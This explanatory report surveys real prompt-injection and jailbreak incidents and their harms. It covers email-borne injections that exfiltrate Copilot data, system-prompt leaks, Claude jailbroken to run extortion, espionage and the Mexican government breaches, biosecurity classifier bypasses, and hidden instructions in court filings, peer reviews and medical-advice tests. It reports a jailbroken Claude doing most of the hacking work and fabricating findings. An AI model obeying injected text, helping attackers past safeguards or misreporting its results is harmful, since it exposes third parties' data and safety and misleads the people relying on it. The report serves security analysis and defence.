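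The Superhuman case involved data of this lasting kind. Superhuman makes an email program with a built-in AI assistant. In January 2026 PromptArmor, a security company that made one of the benchmarks discussed earlier, showed that when a user asked only about her recent mail, a hostile message in her inbox could make the assistant send an outsider the contents of dozens of other messages, including financial, legal and medical ones.

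Many of the people exposed in such a case would never have used the assistant, because a mailbox also contains other people's information. If a lawyer's AI assistant leaks emails, it exposes the secrets of clients who had no say in whether the lawyer installed it. Counting only affected users would therefore underestimate the number of people affected, possibly by a wide margin.

Conversations with an assistant can reveal private details about users. In August 2026, a leak involving xAI's chatbot Grok showed that users' chat histories could also be exposed (research demonstration; undetermined).

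### What the severity scores leave out

SearchLeak gave an attacker at least as much choice of data as EchoLeak did, but its CVSS score was only 6.5 (medium). Microsoft, which published its record of the flaw, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, on 4 June 2026, still rated it critical on its own scale. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* attributes the lower score to the one click that the attack needed.

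Sources disagree on SearchLeak's severity score. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports a CVSS score of 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the National Vulnerability Database, which the US government maintains. The Next Web checked both records and found 6.5 in each. Under the CVSS formula, an easy remote attack that exposes data fully but changes nothing scores 6.5 if the victim has to do something and 7.5 if not, so the 7.5 may have come from an initial score that assumed SearchLeak needed no click.

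A single point for a click seems about right as a measure of how easy an attack is. But a company that repairs its flaws in order of score would treat SearchLeak as a middling problem, and the score doesn't reflect whether the exposed mailbox belongs to an intern or to the head of finance.

It is also unclear whether SearchLeak got past an input detector. Varonis was surprised that the attack worked in the enterprise product, which is supposed to have extra safeguards, but the safeguard it describes in detail works on Copilot's answers, not on incoming text. Microsoft's XPIA detector is meant for instructions that arrive in other people's content. The hostile prompt arrived as if the employee had typed it herself, so the detector may never have checked it.

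Before SearchLeak, Varonis had used a similar one-click method, called Reprompt, to take data from the consumer version of Copilot (research demonstration; undetermined). Varonis reported the flaw in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. The Next Web counts EchoLeak, Reprompt and SearchLeak as three disclosures in six months, but EchoLeak became public a year before SearchLeak.

### ReLeak: a "campaign" without victims

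*Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026), published by the technology site TechRadar on 5 December 2026, describes attacks that researchers carried out as demonstrations. Its headline also refers to a "new ReLeak campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims", which could mislead readers because "campaign" in security news normally means that criminals are attacking real targets.

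The discoverers' own post, *ReLeak* by Simonovich (2026), appeared two days earlier. It presents three "data exfiltration chains" that Cato AI Labs found in Copilot, each a series of flaws that work together. Cato AI Labs is the former Aim Labs team, renamed after Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Russian for "You don't even have to open the email"), and Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, both report that Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks on the day of publication.

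Like EchoLeak, all three ReLeak attacks began with an unread email that Copilot picked up while answering an ordinary question. All three got past Microsoft's injection detector, according to Faisal. One sent data out through images in Copilot's answers, another through documents that Copilot had created, and the third through Copilot's code interpreter, which runs small programs in a supposedly sealed environment.

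The attack through documents would have been particularly hard for a victim to notice, because nothing on her screen would have revealed it. Copilot can save its work as Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF files, which Microsoft's servers process in the background. Antipov reports that in Cato's tests, confidential data leaked between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file.

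Cato's researchers got data directly out of Copilot's code interpreter, even though Microsoft's documentation guarantees that no network traffic can enter or leave such environments. A customer could reasonably have relied on that guarantee. The flaw's severity score was later raised from 7.4 to 8.6. Companies can also use the code interpreter in custom agents they build with Microsoft's tools, but nobody has confirmed that the flaws affected those agents.

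Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed the code interpreter on 17 September, the handling of created files on 11 November and the image route on 15 November, all before any of the flaws became public.

Faisal quotes Cato's conclusion that "too little progress has been made" in the year since EchoLeak. Cato's findings give this some support. Its team got the same kind of email past Microsoft's detector again, and one of its three methods of extracting data resembled the one Varonis had used in SearchLeak a few months before. Copilot had also gained abilities since EchoLeak, such as creating files and running code, which created new ways to extract private data.

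But ReLeak can't show how often Microsoft's detector fails. Cato's researchers had AI agents write test cases, study Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt, and they published the attempts that worked. That procedure could still find a way past a detector that caught 999 of every 1,000 hostile emails. The repeated findings also don't show that Copilot is worse than its rivals. Researchers published at least five sets of Copilot leaks in 18 months, counting CoSnitch, a set of flaws that TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* covered in August 2026 (research demonstration; undetermined). But a widely used product full of company secrets attracts many researchers, and a less popular assistant might have the same flaws without anyone looking for them.

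The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that blocking one route for stolen data doesn't make the model any less likely to follow an attacker's instructions, so much the same email will work once somebody finds another route. The main threat to a company with valuable secrets is the kind of persistent attacker that Cato imitated.

### When an application's own instructions leak

A model's context contains private text from the operator as well as the user. The operator's standing instructions, usually called the system prompt, tell the model what the application is for, what tone to take and what to refuse. Users normally can't see them.

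Extracting an application's hidden instructions is one of the oldest uses of prompt injection. Reddy and Gujral cite a 2022 paper in which Perez and Ribeiro distinguished "goal hijacking", which makes the model do a different task, from "prompt leaking", which makes it reveal its hidden instructions or data. The best-known early example came in February 2023, when a Stanford student, Kevin Liu, got Microsoft's new Bing chatbot to disclose its rules and its internal code name, Sydney. Microsoft confirmed that the rules were genuine.

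Strictly by the definitions, this is a confirmed harm, because Microsoft lost text that it had meant to keep private. The loss seems minor, since the text was about a page of rules for a chatbot and contained nobody's email. It is not known whether a detector was in place.

Microsoft's confirmation matters because when users press a model for its instructions, it can generate convincing fakes. A published "leaked prompt" is weak evidence of a leak unless the operator confirms the text or the same wording appears repeatedly in separate conversations.

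Most system prompt leaks do little damage. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude apps, and xAI has published Grok's, which suggests that these applications don't depend on keeping them secret. A leak might save a competitor some work or embarrass an operator whose prompt contains an instruction to steer customers away from refunds, but neither is a security problem.

A leaked prompt exposes private data when the operator has put something in it that has to stay secret. For example, an online shop's chatbot might have instructions to offer 10% off to customers who complain and never to go above 30%. A customer who reads this can complain and hold out for 30%. If a programmer has also pasted in the password for the order database so that the chatbot can look up deliveries, anyone who reads the prompt and can reach the database can log in and see every customer's name, address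 and purchases.

Some details fall in between, because they do no harm alone but help with a further attack. A system prompt may list the tools the model can use and the data sources connected to it, or describe what the application's filters look for. Without such a list, the stranger who wrote to the office manager had to guess what her assistant could do.

A detector can reduce the number of successful extractions, but the operator should plan for it to miss some. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, advises operators not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. The shop can follow this advice without losing any features. If the surrounding software keeps the database password and looks up only the logged-in customer's orders, the chatbot can still answer questions about deliveries but has no password to reveal.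 The checkout software should enforce the 30% limit by rejecting any larger discount, even if the chatbot has offered one.

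## What follows when a model's safety rules are bypassed?

A shop can limit the discounts its chatbot offers by setting a cap in the checkout software. No such safeguard exists when the model's answer is itself harmful, such as a working program for breaking into a hospital's network. A user who jailbreaks the model gets that answer directly, and the victims are usually third parties, such as the hospital's patients.

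### Why the detector isn't always to blame

Developers have several safeguards against this kind of misuse:

- The input detector scores a request before the model answers it.
- Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests.
- Output checks inspect the answer and can block it or cut it off.
- Account monitoring looks for suspicious patterns across many conversations, so that the developer can ban the user.

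When a jailbreak succeeds, outsiders see only the harmful answer. They can tell that no safeguard stopped it, but not which safeguards were in place or how close any came to blocking it.

Hacking requests are particularly hard for input detectors to classify. An IT administrator may ask a model to list every computer on the network and check which old passwords still work, and a thief who had broken into the network could send the same request. Account monitoring has a better chance of telling them apart because it can track what a user does over several days, though by then the thief may already have taken what he wanted. It also works less well when the thief uses somebody else's account.

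Monitoring catches a lot of people. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking. It found them through automated safeguards and human investigation.

### Extortion and espionage

In the summer of 2025, a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into organisations and blackmail them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) estimates that the operation affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions (confirmed harm; undetermined). The criminal stole social security numbers, bank details, patient records and documents covered by US arms-export rules, and threatened to publish them instead of locking the victims' files as ransomware does.

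Claude scanned for weak entry points, assisted during the break-ins and sorted the stolen files. It also used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands usually ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin but were occasionally higher. Anthropic confirms that data was stolen but doesn't report that anyone paid. Its threat intelligence team investigated, banned the accounts and began building a classifier for this kind of activity. Anthropic named no victims, so outsiders can't easily check its account.

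The espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 caused much more argument. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins (confirmed harm; undetermined). Claude searched for weaknesses, exploited them, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, but Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

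Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because it was sustained, which suggests that monitoring, rather than a check on any single message, caught the campaign. The company spent the next ten days working out how far the group had got, banning accounts and notifying victims.

Several security experts didn't believe the account. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who called it a "marketing stunt". Kevin Beaumont, another researcher, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other organisations could use to check for the same attackers. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that he also saw nothing new in the attackers' methods, and that China's foreign ministry denied supporting hacking. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over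 Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler of the Phobos Group doubts that attackers could get the model to cooperate more than anyone else can. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator alarmed by the report that people seeking "regulatory capture" were playing him.

Most of this criticism is about how independent and novel the attack was, not whether the break-ins happened. Anthropic's own report partly supports the critics. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. The complaint about missing evidence was fair in 2025, but Anthropic published technical indicators for several of the cases in its September 2026 report. Those cases make a largely automated attack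 easier to believe, although the evidence still comes from Anthropic.

### The break-ins at Mexican government agencies

Outsiders have had much better evidence about a series of intrusions in Mexico, because the attacker left records where others could find them. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, found these records, including long conversations with Claude, while looking through public traces of hacking. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), Gambit concluded that the attacker had stolen 150 gigabytes of data. The targets included the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, four state governments, Mexico City's civil registry and Monterrey's water utility (confirmed harm; undetermined).

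Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, which draws on Gambit's later technical report, says that the attackers needed about 40 minutes to get past Claude's guardrails. Claude objected at first and kept refusing some requests throughout the campaign, but after the bypass it generated and ran about 75% of the remote hacking activity. More than 1,000 prompts led to more than 5,000 commands. The attackers also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to turn material from 305 servers into 2,597 reports, which they passed back to Claude.

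OpenAI says its tools refused the attempts to break its rules. Both accounts may be partly right, since a request to summarise a pile of documents gives a model little reason to refuse.

The headline figure is 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so this can't be a count of living victims, and Valverde (2026), in *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government*, describes the records as covering "individuals and entities". The figures for the civil registry are even less certain. Live Science quotes Gambit's report as listing 295 civil records, while SOCRadar, a security company, gives about 220 million for Mexico City. The smaller number is implausibly low for a whole registry and may be missing the word "million", but even 295 million wouldn't match SOCRadar's figure.

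SOCRadar lists 17,000 records of domestic violence victims and 50,000 patient records among the data taken from the state of Jalisco. The domestic violence records are a much smaller loss than others, but they may be the most dangerous, because a violent former partner who got hold of them might learn where a victim now lives. Gambit doesn't know what, if anything, the attackers did with the identities they collected.

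Some agencies deny losing anything. The electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access, and Jalisco said the attack had affected only federal networks. Rankiteo's *Monterrey Water Utility and Civil Registry of Mexico* reports that the tax authority also denied a breach. Valverde reports that a Mexican ministry is investigating whether outsiders broke in or insiders misused their passwords. Gambit had a reason to want attention for its findings, which it published on the day it announced $61 million in funding.

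Anthropic investigated, confirmed that the user had jailbroken Claude, and banned the accounts. Dragos, an industrial security company, also helped examine the water utility's case and analysed more than 350 files the attackers left behind. The misuse of Claude is therefore well established, but the number of stolen records comes mainly from Gambit's count.

### Storm-2139: stolen accounts and sexual images

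A jailbroken model's output can also be harmful in itself. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people for abusing its Azure OpenAI Service, which gives business customers access to OpenAI's models. Two months later it named four defendants, apparently living in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the network Storm-2139. Some members wrote tools to get around the safeguards, others supplied the tools, often for money, and users made harmful images with them. They accessed the service with login credentials that Microsoft's customers had accidentally exposed.

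Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants generated thousands of harmful images, including nonconsensual intimate images of celebrities (confirmed harm; undetermined). The customers lost control of their accounts, though a company can replace a stolen key. The harm to the celebrities, whom Microsoft deliberately didn't name, is harder to undo because nobody can reliably remove a picture from the internet.

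The image generator, DALL·E, had more safeguards than an input detector. OpenAI had removed the most explicit pictures from its training data, taken steps to prevent realistic images of real people's faces and set up prompt filters, and Microsoft had added further safeguards. Because there were several, a harmful output doesn't show which one was weak.

Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit learned more after a court let the company seize one of the network's websites. Suspected members then wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame each other. One of them claimed that a single service had over 3,500 users, which nobody has confirmed. The complaint contains Microsoft's allegations, not a court's findings, though Microsoft runs the servers that produced the images.

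### Later cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose them as its most notable cases, so they aren't typical of misuse. The table lists four of the hacking operations, all labelled both "confirmed harm" and "undetermined".

| Who used Claude | Targets | What they took |
|---|---|---|
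| A group linked to Russian espionage | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Mail from at least eight organisations, and over 300,000 identity records from a North African authority |
| Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Technology suppliers, an airline, an energy company and others | More than a terabyte from one supplier, including millions of payment card records |
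| One French-speaking political activist | 42 organisations connected with European politics | 12 to 26 gigabytes, including party donors' details and students' applications |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Students' personal data from an education company, and citizens' names and addresses from a government agency |

For a month, the activist used only stolen API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a model. Stolen keys weaken monitoring because the traffic appears to come from their owners. The activist also built a dark web site where anyone could search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement.

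A group in northern Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong (attempt in the wild; undetermined).

### How much would have happened anyway?

If the extortionist could have broken into five of the 17 victim organisations without Claude, the model would account for the other 12. Nobody knows the real number, but it greatly affects how much harm a better safeguard would have prevented.

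Some argue that determined attackers have plenty of other tools. The espionage group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source hacking programs, and none of the hacking operations in Anthropic's 2026 report depended on an entirely new technique. In Mexico, Gambit found that the attackers had exploited at least 20 security flaws, which other criminals could also have used. TV Azteca's *Ciberataque filtró datos de instituciones federales, estatales y partidistas en México* (2026) reports that a group called Chronus leaked 2.3 terabytes from Mexican institutions, including the tax authority, in late January 2026. That is about 15 times the volume that Gambit attributes to the attackers who used Claude. It is unclear whether AI played any part in the Chronus leak, but the systems were clearly not well defended.

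Attackers can also use other models. Anyone can download an open model, retrain it to refuse less, and run it on their own computer, where no company can monitor the conversations or close the account. Attackers who use commercial services can spread their work across several of them. Valverde describes a case in which a Russian-speaking attacker used multiple commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries (confirmed harm; undetermined). If one company had blocked that attacker, they might have continued with the others.

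Even when the techniques are old, attacks can do more harm if they are faster, larger in scale and require less skill. In an example from the espionage campaign, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while its human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. At that ratio, one person could in theory supervise more than 20 such jobs at once. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a break-in that went from a single stolen login token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A company whose security staff respond the next morning would be too late to stop that attack, though it might have caught a slower attacker.

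Lower skill requirements also bring in new attackers. Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said of the extortion case that one person could now do what might once have taken a team, according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. Anthropic has an interest in describing its model as powerful, but Dragos reached a similar conclusion about the Monterrey water utility case. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* estimates that Claude cut days or weeks of programming to hours, using methods that were already public.

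Dragos also found that the model had changed what the attackers tried to do. They had shown no previous interest in the utility's industrial equipment. Claude came across a server connected to the control systems, identified it as a valuable target and looked for a way in. The login attempt failed, and Dragos saw no sign that the attackers reached the equipment. The argument about other tools doesn't fit this case very well, because a person who doesn't recognise an industrial control server won't look for a tool to attack it.

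Neither argument fits all the cases. A well-funded state group would have carried on spying without Claude, perhaps on fewer targets, and most of its 30 or so attempts don't seem to have succeeded. Claude probably made much more difference to the extortionist and the political activist, who each did the work of a team. The Mexican case is somewhere in between, because the agencies were exposed to anyone who looked, but a small group would have struggled to sort through data from 305 servers by hand. Storm-2139's users could have switched to open image generators, which would have left the celebrities no better off.

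More output or more automation doesn't always mean more harm. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages, and most of those Anthropic identified drew little visible response from real readers (attempt in the wild; undetermined). Anthropic also notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it investigated in 2026.

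The argument that hackers could use other tools instead is strongest for skilled, patient attackers and weakest for people who couldn't have done the work themselves. A safeguard that stopped only the second group would still have spared many of the victims described here.

### When one miss could be catastrophic

The stakes are much higher when the bypassed rules cover biological and chemical weapons. Unlike the damage from a stolen database, the damage from a pathogen that spreads from person to person may have no limit. Developers therefore use extra classifiers for these subjects and accept far more false alarms than they would elsewhere.

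The more harm a missed hostile request could do, the lower the chance of hostility needed to justify blocking. Suppose a false alarm costs a user $10 in wasted time, and a missed request for help with fraud costs somebody $1,000. Blocking then makes sense whenever the chance that a request is hostile exceeds about 1% (10 ÷ 1,010). If a missed request about a dangerous pathogen has a one-in-a-thousand chance of contributing to an outbreak that costs $1 trillion, the expected cost of the miss is $1 billion, so blocking makes sense at any chance above about one in 100 million. Even if each false alarm cost $10,000 in delayed research, the cut-off would rise only to about one in 100,000.

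These numbers are invented, and the second set would block an enormous amount of legitimate biology research. Developers don't set thresholds that strict, partly because they would obstruct research on vaccines and cures. But the calculation shows why a sensible threshold for fraud is much too lenient for pathogens.

Anthropic says that its 2025 models were far from being able to meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biology, so their safeguards mostly aimed to keep novices away from known weapons. It is no longer confident that the same is true of its current models. It launched Claude Fable 5 with stronger restrictions on a wide range of research that could serve either medicine or weapons.

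The 2026 report includes five biology cases in which scientists, or services working for them, got around Anthropic's ban on use in their countries (attempts in the wild; known pass in at least three). Anthropic doesn't allege that any of the scientists meant to cause harm. The results varied with the subject:

- The classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The block led to an investigation and bans, but the service that had passed on the requests was back within days. Its developers had already arranged to send requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model.
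- A researcher on bird flu could get help only from Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged that this help was mostly clerical and far less useful than its better models would have given.
- A grant application about the family of viruses that includes smallpox went through. Claude Opus 5 drafted all of it in about an hour, and the classifier didn't intervene because the work was about weakening a virus.
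- Two projects on venoms and toxins also went ahead largely unhindered. The classifier is meant to keep novices away from known weapons, and these were experts designing new molecules that could become painkillers or poisons.

The bird flu case is the best evidence here that a classifier can reduce harm without completely stopping the user. The chikungunya case supports the argument that blocked users turn to other tools, since the block on one company's model mainly sent the requests to another's. In the last three cases, the classifier worked as its designers intended, but they still aren't sure that the result was safe.

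Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't both permit the benefits and prevent the harm in highly technical areas. It now thinks the only safe way to offer a model's most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. Such a programme would check who is asking, which an input classifier can't do. However, a criminal who can't get past the classifier could try to steal a trusted user's account.

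Government testers have found that biological safeguards are much stronger than they used to be, but not secure. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before and after release, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested, though the effort required was rising quickly. Its experts needed minutes to bypass one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and several hours for another model released six months later. Safeguards that take experts several hours to bypass would probably stop most novices, but not a state laboratory. The report predates Claude Fable 5, which has stronger restrictions.

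## How have missed prompts changed what applications tell people?

In most of the jailbreak cases, the user wanted the harmful answer. A hostile prompt can also do damage, without stealing anything, by changing an answer that someone else relies on. A lawyer might read a summary that skips the weakest part of her opponent's case, or a manager might read a glowing assessment of a job applicant, without knowing that an outsider had influenced what it said.

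It matters a great deal whether the reader knows that a hostile prompt has changed the answer. A customer who talks a chatbot into saying something absurd knows why it said that, but someone whose assistant has read a document with hidden instructions sees only a normal-looking answer.

### Chatbots that customers manipulated openly

The two best-known early cases were of the open kind. In December 2023 a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in California got its chatbot to agree to sell him a new car for one dollar and to call the offer legally binding. The dealer didn't honour the offer and took the chatbot down. A month later a customer of the parcel company DPD, who was trying to trace a missing delivery in Britain, got its chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how useless the company was. DPD switched off the AI part of the chatbot and blamed a recent update. (Both: attempt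 in the wild; undetermined.)

The incidents embarrassed both companies but did not deceive either customer. The dealer would have lost money only if its own software or a court had treated the chatbot's promise as a sale.

### A court filing with a hidden message

On 24 July 2026, a man suing a weight-loss company without a lawyer filed a motion in Connecticut's Superior Court, again asking for a default (a ruling against a defendant who fails to respond properly) that the clerk had already refused. The motion also contained text, invisible to human readers but readable by software, that told any AI system reading the document to take the plaintiff's side and treat the clerk's refusal as a mistake to correct (attempt in the wild; undetermined). Berman (2026) quotes the court's decision at length in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*.

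There is no sign that any AI system followed the injected prompt. The judge, Walter Spader, was reading on paper and noticed odd stretches of blank space. Connecticut's courts don't use AI to review filings, and Antipov reports that Spader rejected the motion on its merits. OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026) wrongly states that the court does not use AI at all. Spader used Google's Gemini to translate a Brazilian ruling for this decision, and an AI feature of the legal database Westlaw to check his authorities.

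According to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, reporters gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision, and it ruled against the plaintiff. When they asked about hidden instructions, it replied that it had noticed and ignored them. The ruling is better evidence than the reply, because a model's account of what influenced it isn't reliable, but this was only one test of one product. ChatGPT apparently mentioned the hidden text only when asked, so a lawyer who wanted a quick summary might never have learned that it was there.

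The defendant's lawyers were another possible target. Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), by the attorney who publicised the case, points out that lawyers now routinely run their opponents' documents through AI tools. It is unclear whether the defendant's lawyers did so in this case.

The court warned the plaintiff on 31 July and called him to a hearing. He kept hiding text in his filings, although the later messages were jokes, including a link to a cartoon clip. At the hearing he said he had been auditing the court to find out whether a machine was reading his papers. He later expanded on this defence to 404 Media, saying that if no AI system read the filing, nobody would discover the instruction, and if one did, the audit had worked.

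That leaves out the most important outcome, in which a system obeys the instruction and gives somebody a slanted answer. The instruction asked for a result in the plaintiff's favour, though an auditor who only wanted to detect AI could have asked for a harmless sign. Spader didn't believe the explanation either, and said that anyone who wanted to address an AI reader could have used visible text. He compared the hidden text to a private message to the judge that the other side can't see or answer.

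On 6 August the judge withdrew the plaintiff's right to file electronically, so the plaintiff now has to bring his documents to the clerk's office on paper. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* describes this as generous, since there was no fine and the lawsuit continues.

The Brazilian ruling that Spader had translated concerned two lawyers who, earlier in 2026, hid text in a petition to a labour court so that an AI system would challenge the petition only superficially. In this case the court did use an AI tool, and Antipov reports that the tool found and blocked the text, so this real-world attempt was not a miss. The court still fined the lawyers and referred them to their professional body.

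About a year before the Connecticut filing, Schlegel, a Louisiana judge, asked in *Are We Reading the Same Brief?* whether court software might sometimes take in one document while the judge reads another. He called it a thought exercise and hoped it would prove unnecessary.

### Instructions to the reviewers of research papers

Scientific journals and conferences ask other researchers to review each paper before accepting it, and some reviewers hand part of this slow, unpaid work to a language model. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions in 17 preprints, which are papers that authors post online, often before review. The instructions asked AI reviewers for a favourable assessment. These were real attempts, but whether they worked is undetermined.

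Nobody has shown that any of these papers got through review because of its hidden text. The count is a minimum. The blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science notes that more careful cheats could have removed the instructions before posting their papers publicly, and that some authors later updated theirs. It suggests that conferences search the versions submitted to them, which would give a much better count. It traces the idea to a social media post and a research paper from late 2024, both meant to expose the weakness rather than profit from it.

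The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest in the field, rejected some people's defence of the hidden text as a trap for lazy reviewers. In a statement that Willison reproduces, ICML called a hidden request for a favourable review scientific misconduct, even though its reviewers weren't allowed to use language models. It compared this to an author offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to take one. ICML did accept hidden prompts whose only purpose is to detect AI use.

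ICML then used such prompts itself. Its *LLM Policy* for 2026 had two sets of rules, one that banned reviewers from using language models and one that allowed some help, such as with understanding a paper. To catch people who broke the ban, the organisers hid instructions in the submitted papers. These would subtly change any review that a model wrote after reading the file, in a way the organisers could look for.

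*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because reviewers who were also authors had broken its policy on LLM use in reviews. (Versions of the post give the number of these reviewers as either 398 or 506.) According to ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, a reviewer's violation can lead to the rejection of every paper they co-wrote, whatever its merit. The organisers also deleted the offending reviews, so some other authors had to wait for replacements.

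This case is the strongest evidence so far that hidden text changes what people do with a model's answer in real use. Hundreds of machine learning experts submitted reviews that someone else's instructions had altered, and evidently didn't notice. The case most resembles a research demonstration, because the organisers planted the text to enforce a rule. It is not known whether the text got past a detector.

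The success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many other reviewers used a model that ignored the instructions. A prompt can also change a review's wording more easily than its verdict. A model that adds an odd phrase might still refuse to recommend a bad paper, and if it did recommend one, the reviewer would be more likely to notice that than the phrase. Agarwal and colleagues make no claim about the quality of the reviews they removed.

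The method has spread to NeurIPS, another large AI conference. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences’ use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* quotes Sara Atito of the University of Surrey, who found the same prompt in all four papers she was reviewing and in the conference's copy of her own. She calls it a "poor mechanism" that puts too much blame on reviewers. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, defends the method as workable. NeurIPS had to tell reviewers who spotted the prompts not to hold them against the papers, because the prompts can make honest authors appear to be cheating.

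### The medical-advice study

Patients who ask a chatbot for medical advice usually have much less to check the answer against than reviewers and judges, who can go back to the original document. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (JAMA Network Open, December 2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues tested how injected instructions could change that advice. They used simulated conversations, so no patient was at risk (research demonstration; undetermined).

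The team wrote 12 scenarios, each with an unsuitable treatment for the injected text to promote. Some were fairly mild, such as red ginseng for high blood pressure. Others were dangerous, such as an opioid for a tension headache, or thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy. In each conversation the patient described a complaint, the model responded, and the patient asked for a treatment. The researchers' software added hostile instructions to that message, sometimes with invented medical evidence. The model then recommended a treatment, the patient asked whether it was safe, and the model gave follow-up advice.

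They ran every scenario on each of three small commercial models, three times with the injection and three times without it, for a total of 108 conversations of each kind. The models recommended the unsuitable treatment in 102 conversations (94.4%) with the injection and 4 (3.7%) without it.

| Model | Conversations with injected text | Unsafe recommendation | Unsafe advice after the safety question |
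|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 | 36 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 | 36 | 31 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36 | 30 | 14 |

The last column is perhaps the most worrying. It shows that the bad advice persisted in 75 of 108 conversations (69%) after a follow-up question about whether it was safe. A sensible patient who doubts the advice will ask that question, but asking the same model is a poor check while the hostile text is still part of the conversation.

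Claude 3 Haiku refused all three times to recommend thalidomide, while the other two models recommended it every time. Lee and colleagues then tried the thalidomide scenario on the companies' leading models of the time, using a different version of the attack. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the unsafe recommendation in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave it in four out of five. None of the three gave it without the injection.

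Five runs are too few to rank the three models, because an attack that works 80% of the time would still succeed in all five about a third of the time. The results do show that none of the three was close to immune to this attack. All six models are now old. Newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra resist injection far better in the office tests described earlier, but those tests didn't involve medical advice.

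The paper's counts are also inconsistent. It reports success in 33 of 36 conversations in the most dangerous group, but its own list puts five scenarios in that group, which makes 45 conversations. The paper seems to have swapped the figures for the two most dangerous groups, and the correct count is probably 42 of 45. That would change the success rate only from 92% to 93%, so the conclusion still holds.

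A bigger limitation is that the study's code changed the patient's own message before it reached the model, as a malicious browser extension might, so the model couldn't tell which words were the patient's. An attacker with that much control over the browser could probably also rewrite the answer on the screen, even if the model resisted the attack. Hidden text on a health website would be a more practical route for most attackers, but the study didn't test it. The study also used general-purpose models, described no separate input detector and involved no clinician, so 94% isn't an estimate of the risk in a hospital's product.

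### When does an altered answer cause a loss?

An altered answer does harm only if somebody acts on it, which depends partly on whether they can and will check it. Spader had the whole filing and the ICML reviewers had the whole papers, so they could check the answers against them. But people often use a model to avoid reading the original, so they may skip even an easy check. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025) predicts the same problem wherever a busy person has to evaluate someone else's writing. In hiring, for example, applicants already routinely hide commands in their résumés, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (attempts in the wild; undetermined).

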